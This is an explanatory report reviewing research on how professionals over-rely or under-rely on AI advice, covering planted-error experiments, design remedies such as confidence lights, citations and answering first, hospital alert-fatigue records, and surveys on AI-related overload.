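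Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed 457 clinicians in 13 US states nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, according to The Hospitalist. Baseline accuracy was about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An unbiased AI raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with explanations. A systematically biased AI lowered accuracy significantly, and Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that this happened even though the clinicians could see explanations.

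*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as a working paper in 2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The title refers to the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly, even though both may look equally difficult to a person.

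On a product-development task that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, did it 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. The researchers chose another task, a business case, because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in Big Think that the case combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Consultants working without AI solved it 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% for the two groups with AI, so having AI made their performance worse. A current model, several generations newer than GPT-4, might well solve the case, but consultants would still need to recognise the tasks it can't do.

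Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who led that study, also tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort. According to Mollick, whom Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, they also made worse decisions than recruiters with a lower-quality AI or none. The checking model predicts this pattern. However, the recruiters' task was unusual. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the résumés, and they may have been more willing to leave that to an algorithm than a judgement they make every day.

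### Experts who made too little use of good advice

Other experiments found the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance. Given the model's own score, its output could have helped the physicians much more than it did.

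The radiologists in Alex Moehring's study, described earlier, also gave the AI too little weight. Experiments with planted errors tend to miss this under-reliance. If most of the analysis covers cases where the advice is wrong, a professional who ignores all advice appears to have excellent judgement.

The physicians in the Pakistani companion trial gained 28 points from a similar chatbot, so doctors can benefit from good advice. The two trials differed in their participants, cases and model version, among other things, and any of these could explain the different results.

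### Penalties for overruling the AI

Professionals may also follow advice they doubt because they expect a penalty for overruling it, as in the model by Lagziel and Tsodikovich. A laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam suggests that managers do impose such penalties.

In one experiment, decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then awarded them bonuses. The researchers also varied how many of the recommendations managers saw, showing some managers all of them and others one or none (ResponseSource, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*). Managers gave smaller bonuses to people who had not followed the AI's advice, even when ignoring it led to a better decision (Workplace Journal, *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct*, 2025).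 The penalty was especially likely after a bad outcome, according to Gaskell (*Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*).

A loan officer who has information about an applicant that the AI lacks would have good reason to keep it to herself under such a manager. She might have no automation bias, and training her to notice AI errors would do little good. However, a laboratory bonus is only a rough substitute for career incentives, and real managers often know their staff well enough to ask why they overruled the system.

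### Experience, time pressure and the accuracy of the AI

Two breast-imaging experiments compared people at different levels of experience. The newer one appears in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Each resident saw a randomly chosen version of the estimate, either right or wrong.

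| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Dratsch and colleagues: BI-RADS category** | | |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| **Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: recommended next step** | | |
| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

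Experience helped in both experiments, but the wrong advice had almost no effect on senior residents, while fully qualified radiologists lost more than a third of their accurate readings. The most likely reason is that the residents' task made errors easier to see. They read written descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images, and each wrong risk estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points. Senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for junior residents. When the AI's risk estimate for a cancer was too low, the share of junior residents' recommendations that were correct fell from 92% to 48%.

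The more experienced pathologists, too, relied less on the advice. On a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1, those with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could also lead experienced staff to reject good advice. Long experience does not guarantee protection from errors in the advice. The physicians in the drug experiment averaged 13 years of experience, and the teachers' response to the AI label did not vary with how long they had taught. Skill at the particular task seems to protect people more than seniority does, and confidence with technology may not protect them at all.

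The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from the pathology experiment, in which a ten-second limit made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but no more frequent. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgements with the limit and 19 without it, too few to rule out a moderate change in frequency. The AI helped at least as much under time pressure, cutting the average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the limit and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it, though the difference between those gains could be due to chance. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from a backlog of samples, and a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult one, which the limit did not allow.

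Professionals adjust to the accuracy of the advice they receive, but only partly. The pathologists gave less weight to estimates that were worse than their own, yet still moved towards them. The recruiters became less careful when the system was generally good, which is reasonable until it gets a case wrong.

### Limits of planted errors

Researchers can't ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so these medical experiments use invented cases or old images. A doctor reading a written case cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might reveal bad advice in real practice. She also knows that no one will be hurt, which may make her less careful.

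The error rates in these experiments are far above what an organisation would normally tolerate. In the Pakistan trial, half of the cases in one group had flawed advice, and in the two mammography studies the advice was wrong on 12 of 40 and 28 of 60 images. Someone who sees several bad suggestions within an hour may start to check more carefully. If so, the experiments understate how often people accept a rare error after months of good advice.

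High error rates in these experiments also make an AI look more harmful overall than it would be in practice. In the Nottingham study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, and readers' detection of those missed cancers fell by 32 percentage points. If a system in ordinary use missed only one cancer in ten, the same drop would cause readers to miss about 3 more cancers in every 100. The system would offset that loss if it raised their detection of the other 90 by about 4 percentage points. An experiment with planted errors can estimate the harm per error, but the overall effect also depends on how often errors occur and how much the correct advice helps.

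Sample size is a further problem. Ten readers with 60 mammograms each produce 600 readings, but these reflect the habits of only ten people. Sánchez classes the medical evidence of harm from wrong advice as a "signal", meaning it rests on single studies or weak designs and needs confirmation. Most of the larger experiments got more participants by simplifying the task. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, 1,339 teachers each graded one exercise with the right and wrong answers already marked, and the physicians in the drug experiment knew only their patients' disease and the AI's label.

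## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

Experiments with planted errors can also test remedies, which usually change what appears on the screen or the order in which people work. A fair test must measure both how much more wrong advice people reject and how much right advice they reject as well. If a notice reading "this system is often wrong" made people ignore the system altogether, it would end over-reliance but might make their decisions worse.

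### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team, which ran the Pakistani trials described earlier, tested a behavioural nudge (a change to the display that steers people without limiting their choices). In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation on each. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the nudge.

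The top of these physicians' ChatGPT panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below that, the recommendation carried a numeric rating and a coloured light. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers used the average to set the colour. Under the rule in the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT were usually right 85% of the time, an average of 80% would give a red light and 95% an orange one. The control group saw the recommendations as plain text.

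In the checking formula, p is the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. The light changes that estimate case by case. A physician who knows only that ChatGPT is usually right has little reason to check one recommendation more carefully than another.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused among physicians in the team's earlier trial, which used an older version of ChatGPT. Under the registered plan, both groups had the same session of about 75 minutes, so the gain came without extra time to read the added signals.

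The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it does not show the separate effects on sound and flawed advice. If the nudge made no difference where the advice was sound, it added about 15 points where the advice was flawed. If it also made physicians doubt sound advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger, and a loss on the others partly offset it in the average. Some loss is plausible, because few recommendations can reach 100% and much of the sound advice probably carried an orange light.

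The light also gives the physician a second opinion from other models, so it is more than a nudge. Planted errors may be easier for those models to detect than real ones. The researchers wrote the errors into the text, so even GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and a model from the same family might rate them highly.

People follow confidence figures even when the figures don't indicate accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They chose the claims so that the AI was right equally often whether its stated certainty was high or low. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A traffic light that tracked errors badly would probably influence physicians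 just as easily.

### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that users can judge the AI's reasoning as well as its answer. This works when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task, as it did with the hard mazes described earlier. Suppose an AI tells a lawyer that a contract has no right of early termination because clause 14 covers only renewal. She can read clause 14 in a minute and see whether the AI is right about it.

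A heatmap over a scan shows a radiologist which area influenced the software, but she still has to decide whether that area is cancer, which was her original task. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to the AI's diagnoses, whether or not these were correct.

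An explanation may also be a poor account of how the AI reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it matches what the model did). For example, an AI may attribute a loan rejection to the applicant's short employment history when the postcode had more influence on the score. The loan officer can confirm the short employment history, and will then feel that she has checked the decision.

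In 2025, Romeo and Conti published a systematic review of 35 studies of automation bias from psychology, neuroscience, human factors engineering and human-computer interaction. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce the bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. The disappointing results therefore extend across professions and types of explanation. Putting more effort into verification did reduce complacency, and Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt users to check for themselves. Their search ended in April 2025, so it missed the newest experiments with language models.

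Warren and colleagues compared two kinds of written explanation with no explanation. One kind justified the AI's verdict, and the other explained why the AI was uncertain, for instance because two documents conflicted. Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when the explanation justified the verdict, 32% when it explained the uncertainty and 36% when there was no explanation. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The explanations also did not make over-reliance measurably worse, perhaps because every participant could open the documents behind the verdict.

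### Showing the sources

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, each claim came with two documents that participants could open on the same screen. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier experiments people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence inside the tool, one click away, seems an easy improvement. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much over-reliance they prevented. Participants also sent 27% of the correct verdicts for more research, which would take noticeable extra time in a newsroom or a bank.

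Participants who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less, so the documents least helped the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable.

Evidence can also make the AI's advice redundant. In early test sessions without a time limit, people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers added a limit and reworded the question. A proposal called evaluative AI would leave out the AI's verdict and give people only the evidence for and against each option. Warren and colleagues note that few experiments have tested how people use evidence in this way.

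Some evidence is too hard to use even when it is on the screen, as happened with the physicians in the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues. A cited passage is easier to use because the reader can compare it directly with the claim.

Chanda and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries use CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each, marked whether each cited passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

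The results varied greatly with how the physicians judged the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong at first, CORA right:** switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **Physician right at first, CORA wrong:** kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the citations looked irrelevant, but when one looked supportive, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably distinguish a passage that settled the question from one that was only about the right disease or drug. This weakens citations as a safeguard, because a language model that gives a wrong answer can usually find a passage on the same subject.

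The evidence for the harmful effect comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the quality of the citations at random. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. An experiment that randomly attached good or bad citations to both right and wrong answers would show how much the citations themselves matter.

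### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is designed to make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer, usually by requiring them to record their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed it in *To Trust or to Think* because people rarely think analytically about each piece of advice, and adding explanations did not seem to change that. They found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

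By the time the advice appears, the person has already done most of the work of checking it. She then looks again only at cases where she and the AI disagree, so the method can't catch errors that they both make.

Later results are mixed. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer helped the trainee teachers mentioned earlier, but the order made little difference in the randomised trial with clinicians. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first, yet they dropped their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer at once, so answering first may have prevented other errors.

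Answering first also risks anchoring people on their own view. The same physicians rejected CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where their own was wrong, although some of these rejections may reflect healthy scepticism.

The larger drawback of requiring a first decision is that it takes more time. If a loan officer needs five minutes to assess an application alone and one minute to review an AI's assessment, 40 applications take 40 minutes with the AI's assessments. If she has to decide before seeing them, the applications take at least 200 minutes. The bank still gains a second opinion, but it loses the time saving that probably led it to buy the system. Requiring a first decision only where mistakes are expensive would save some of that time but leave the other cases without the protection.

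### "Look here" or "do this"

The AI can also point out an important decision and leave the answer to the person. On a hospital ward, such an attention signal might read "vital signs worsening", while an action signal would name a diagnosis and a treatment. An attention signal gives the person no recommendation to accept too easily.

RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) summarises a chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani that compared two forms of AI advice. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 players with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as critical but did not suggest a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

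Players did better with either recommended moves or attention signals than without help, and the recommended moves helped most at the moment they appeared. But INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that on the moves following a recommendation, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. After an attention signal, players slowed down and thought, and their later moves improved as well.

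The researchers call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The players had good reason to accept the recommendations, which were highly accurate, but doing so hurt them later, when they had to continue from a position they had not thought through.

Laziness may not fully explain over-reliance. A chess engine chooses the best move assuming perfect play afterwards, which few people can manage. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time with perfect play but 45% of the time for a club player, while a simpler move wins 75% and 60% of the time, respectively. The engine would recommend the first move, even though the club player should choose the simpler one. Even a player who had studied the engine's move carefully might struggle after playing it.

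Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an assistant that looks for the second kind of move. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how often they would go on to win. For each possible move, the assistant estimates the player's expected result if she then plays as usual. It subtracts her expected result without help to find the benefit of intervening, and uses its limited interventions where this benefit is largest. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, this significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players and matched the engine's recommendations for high-skill players.

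The choice of signal should therefore depend on the user. Attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but weaker players gained less, because knowing that a position is critical is little help if they cannot find the right move. INSEAD Knowledge also favours action signals when there is no time to think, such as when a pilot must avoid a mid-air collision. The worse decisions that follow a recommendation may also matter less in some professions than in chess. A loan officer's next applicant is a new case, whereas a doctor who starts a treatment she did not choose has to manage it for weeks.

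### When the remedy adds to the load

Most of these remedies give people more to read or do, which could itself overload them. Warren and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for this concern. Of the participants without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People seem to have limited attention for checking, and the explanation used some of it. Some participants also found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

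AI advice can crowd out other information. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was potentially most useful. When the AI's prediction was displayed beside it, the history helped less in those cases than in others. A hospital that adds more background information to the screen to reduce over-reliance can't assume that its doctors will use it.

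The nudge trial, by contrast, shows that a small addition can be worth the time it takes within a fixed session. A coloured light takes a second to read and shows where to spend the remaining time. Suppose an employee receives 100 recommendations a day, 10 of them wrong, and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 200 minutes, or 20 minutes for each error found. If a warning light marks 20 recommendations, including 7 of the wrong ones, checking those takes 40 minutes, or about 6 minutes for each error found. But the light also makes 13 sound recommendations look suspicious, and the employee will probably read the 3 unmarked errors less carefully than before.

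Research on recruitment also favours selective help. According to RealKM, people decided best when the AI advised them only if they were uncertain or had made a mistake. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes that designers remove detail, for instance by replacing precise risk scores with a few broad categories.

The experiments may still understate the burden at work. Chanda and colleagues left out questions for which CORA cited more than five passages, and they highlighted the relevant sentences in the passages for the remaining questions. The sessions were also short, about 75 minutes for the nudge trial and 30 for the fact-checking experiment. Doctors who dismiss drug warnings out of habit have usually seen many of them, and a coloured light could likewise lose its effect after several months.

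## Alert records, diaries and surveys on overload

People start to dismiss warnings out of habit over months of ordinary work, which a short experiment cannot reproduce. Hospital alert records cover periods that long and show how staff responded to each alert, often with a brief reason for dismissing it, though the stated reason may not be the real one. People report on their work every day for a while in diary studies and only once in surveys. The alert records cover millions of decisions, but nearly all were made with older software that did not use AI. The diaries and surveys cover current AI tools but rely on people's judgments of their own workload and performance.

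### How often clinicians override alerts

Researchers often write that clinicians override 49% to 96% of medication alerts. That range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, so the data behind it are at least 20 years old. Later studies give similar figures. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions.

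*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted 4.4 million medication alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered.

All of these figures come from conventional prescribing software, which generally follows fixed rules. It might show a warning whenever a doctor prescribes a listed pair of dangerous drugs, whatever the patient's circumstances. An AI system can also consider the patient's kidney function, other drugs and history, so clinicians might override its alerts less often. Alruwaili and colleagues' review of medication safety found single-hospital studies suggesting that machine learning could filter out useless alerts, but no randomised trial across several hospitals that tested whether this reduced harm from drugs. Records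 of how clinicians respond to AI alerts are much scarcer, although clinics in Kenya have recently produced some.

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when, for example, a patient's heart rate crosses a set limit, so their alarm figures are a different measure from the figures for prescribing software, though the two are sometimes quoted together. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, an intensive-care nurse may hear 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift, most of them false or unimportant. One unit produced 2,184 alarms in 48 hours, about one every 80 seconds, and 63.8% were false. Wearable monitors may bring the same problem to ordinary wards. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that wearables helped staff notice deteriorating patients earlier but also created alarm overload.

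### Why an override may be correct

Clinicians often have good reason to dismiss an alert. If a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years, a warning about the combination is accurate but useless to the doctor renewing the prescription. A high override rate may therefore result from poor alerts rather than from staff who have stopped paying attention.

Researchers have to examine individual cases to find out how many overrides are appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The alert software used about 5,000 rules, which the hospitals had already revised to reduce false alarms. Prescribers still overrode 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates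 and judged 68% of the 496 appropriate.

If that proportion held for all overrides, prescribers correctly dismissed about 41% of all alerts and wrongly dismissed about 19%. The wrong dismissals are the ones that matter for safety, and they make up less than a third of overrides. The 19% may be too high, since the sample came from the people who overrode most. Even so, it would amount to more than 4,700 alerts over three years, each about a combination that could seriously harm a patient.

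Prescribers can follow an alert's advice and still be recorded as overriding it. When the software prompted them for a reason, the most common one was "will monitor as recommended", which means keeping the prescription but ordering the tests that the alert called for. However, of 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, only 43 had the promised monitoring recorded in the patient's chart.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. Each study set its own criteria, so some of the variation probably reflects how strict the experts were. A hospital can't tell from its override rate alone whether doctors are dismissing useless alerts or carelessly overriding useful ones.

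How doctors respond to an alert is also a poor measure of fatigue. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospitals. Many recognised familiar alerts from a keyword or the layout and closed them without feeling fatigued. Some of these alerts were still useful because they prompted a moment's thought. Other doctors found alerts tiring because they took effort to interpret. Such a doctor might read every alert carefully and accept it, and the hospital's records would show no sign of fatigue.

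Some of the doctors did describe dismissing alerts out of habit, which is what people usually mean by alert fatigue. One compared it to "whack-a-mole". Making a mistake could break the habit, but it tended to return after a period without mistakes. Because the doctors were only 20 volunteers, their accounts can't show how common any of this is.

### Whether more alerts mean less attention

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software issued reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, based on a patient's age, sex and diagnosis, and warned about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received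 per patient visit.

The 30% drop with each additional reminder is relative. A doctor who accepts 20% of reminders when she sees three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. The number she accepts per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.49, so adding reminders would reduce the recommended care she provides.

That calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance. The study can't establish this, because it compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician with more and fewer reminders. Ignoring reminders could also lead to more of them. For example, if a doctor does not order a flu vaccine, the software may well remind her again at the patient's next visit. The same problem affects another finding, that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient.

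Other results in the study do not fit a simple account of overload. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. Those who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. They accepted under 1% of the drug warnings, so that rate could hardly fall further.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for signs that clinicians gradually stop noticing an alert. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no decline in acceptance. This is evidence against the gradual shift to habitual dismissal that Alruwaili and colleagues describe, although six reminders is a small sample. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

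Research comparing hospitals is no more consistent. The 2006 review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but hospitals with many alerts may also differ from others in other ways. A better approach is to remove some alerts and see how staff respond to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after irrelevant alerts were switched off. But the rate can fall even if staff treat the remaining alerts exactly as before. If they override 90 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, the rate falls from 90% to 80% (40 of 50). The useful comparison is how often staff accept the same important alerts before and after the change.

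A review by Alruwaili and colleagues describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The review cites a paper by Slight and colleagues for this, but that paper covers American primary care and makes no comparison by shift. The review also cites it for override rates consistently above 90%, when the actual figure was 60%. The nurse comparison may exist somewhere else, but without a traceable source it is not evidence for a limit of 20 alerts per shift. This report's earlier account of habitual dismissal mentioned the same British research, so that account has less support than it seemed to.

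### Learning and overload on the same day

Daily diaries are the closest equivalent to alert logs for office workers who use AI. In *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked employees about their experience with AI that assists workers rather than replacing them. When employees used it often during a workday, they gained more knowledge, which was linked to better performance by the end of the day. They also experienced more information overload, which was linked to worse performance and poorer recovery from work.

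A lawyer who spends a day questioning an AI system about an unfamiliar area of law might well learn the main cases and also end up with forty pages of answers that she hasn't had time to absorb. If her firm limited her to a few questions a day, she would have less to read but would also learn less. To choose a sensible limit, the firm would need to know when another question would do more harm than good, and it can't work that out just from knowing that both effects exist.

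The effects of AI use also depended on employees' openness to new experience and their mood during the day, so a limit that suits one employee may not suit a colleague, or the same employee on another day.

Diaries have an advantage over a single survey because people report on the day they have just had, and researchers can compare a person's days of heavy AI use with their days of light use. This comparison controls for differences between people, such as one having a harder job than another, but not for differences between days. A deadline may make a lawyer both use AI more and feel overloaded, in which case taking the AI away would make her day worse.

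### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey in *Harvard Business Review* on what they called AI "brain fry". BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* reports a sample of 1,488 US workers at large companies. All worked full-time, and 41% were in leadership roles, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers report highest rates of AI brain fry, report finds*.

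Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of AI users surveyed said they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described a "buzzing" feeling, headaches or slower decisions. Because the question asked about any such experience, the 14% includes people who felt this way once as well as those who feel it every day. Respondents also had to judge whether AI caused their fatigue, which is hard after a long day of doing many things.

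In the survey's most quoted result, workers said they were more productive when using up to three AI tools, but self-reported productivity fell sharply among those using four or more (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*). Some coverage has treated three tools as a ceiling. Search Engine Journal, for example, advised marketing teams to consider the "three-tool productivity ceiling" when organising work.

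The survey can't support such a ceiling, mainly because people were not randomly assigned a number of tools. Imagine 1,000 workers, half in hectic jobs and half in calm ones. In the hectic jobs, 50% feel overloaded and 30% use four or more tools. In the calm jobs, 10% feel overloaded and 10% use that many. Suppose the tools have no effect on overload. Among the 200 people with four or more tools, 80 would feel overloaded (40%), compared with 220 of the other 800 (about 28%). In a survey, heavy users would report more overload, but taking a tool away from them would not reduce it.

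This kind of selection is likely. Axios reports that the workers most at risk were early adopters, and that some were known as high performers. They may have had more work to begin with. Because people answered the survey only once, in January 2026, it also can't show whether they became less productive after adding a fourth tool or added one because the first three weren't helping.

Productivity was also self-reported. Someone who switches between four tools may feel scattered while finishing more work, or feel efficient while making mistakes that a colleague has to correct. To set a limit, an employer would need to measure the work itself, for example by counting completed cases and errors.

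The number of tools is a crude measure of workload. One chatbot that produces long legal memos may take more attention than four tools that transcribe meetings and sort email. In the survey, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting its text, reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Using AI to replace routine tasks was associated with less brain fry. These comparisons have the same selection problem, but they suggest that an employer should look first at how much output each person has to check.

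BCG has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on how to introduce AI. Rogelberg reports that Julie Bedard, a BCG partner and one of the survey's authors, recommends redesigning jobs and training staff, both services that consultancies sell. This is a reason to want an independent repeat of the survey before relying on its figures, though it does not make them wrong. Bedard described the findings as an early warning, not a reason to stop using AI, and did not call for a cap on tools.

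Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers concluded that AI had intensified employees' work, leaving them with more information to process and less separation between work and the rest of life. Following people for months gives better evidence than asking them once, but a single technology company is a narrow basis for advice to hospitals or banks.

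### An experiment on how much to use a chatbot

To find a limit, researchers must assign people different amounts of AI use and compare the results. Cristofaro and Giardino did this in *Human–AI synergy* with 123 professional product developers. In March 2025, participants had 90 minutes to think of improvements to a cleaning device. One group had no AI, another could interact with ChatGPT up to 15 times, and the third had to interact with it at least 16 times.

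| | Ideas per person | Minutes spent | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 3.1 | 30.3 | 1.0 |
| **1–15 interactions** | 12.3 | 50.2 | 0.3 |
| **16 or more interactions** | 7.2 | 35.5 | 1.7 |

The overconfidence score is the gap between participants' ratings of their own ideas and experts' ratings. The moderate-use group did best on every measure, which matches the upside-down U that business researchers have proposed for information in general. Cristofaro and Giardino estimated from the number of ideas that about 15 interactions was best, and they recommend that managers cap AI use in such sessions.

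The experiment avoids the survey's selection problem, but its reported figures are inconsistent. Experts gave each idea 1 to 3 points for originality, and each participant's total was reportedly the sum of those points. The moderate group averaged 12.3 ideas, so its average total should be at least 12.3, but the paper reports 6.2. The statistical tests also do not match the averages. For time spent, the paper reports an F value of 18.4, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 417. The paper also reports no significant difference between averages of 3.1 and 7.2 ideas, although the spread within each group was small enough that the difference should have been clearly significant.

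The paper is unclear about what 15 interactions means. It counts a question and its answer as a single exchange in one place but counts "prompts or responses" in another, which would make 15 interactions only seven or eight exchanges. The cut-off came from a pilot with 36 people.

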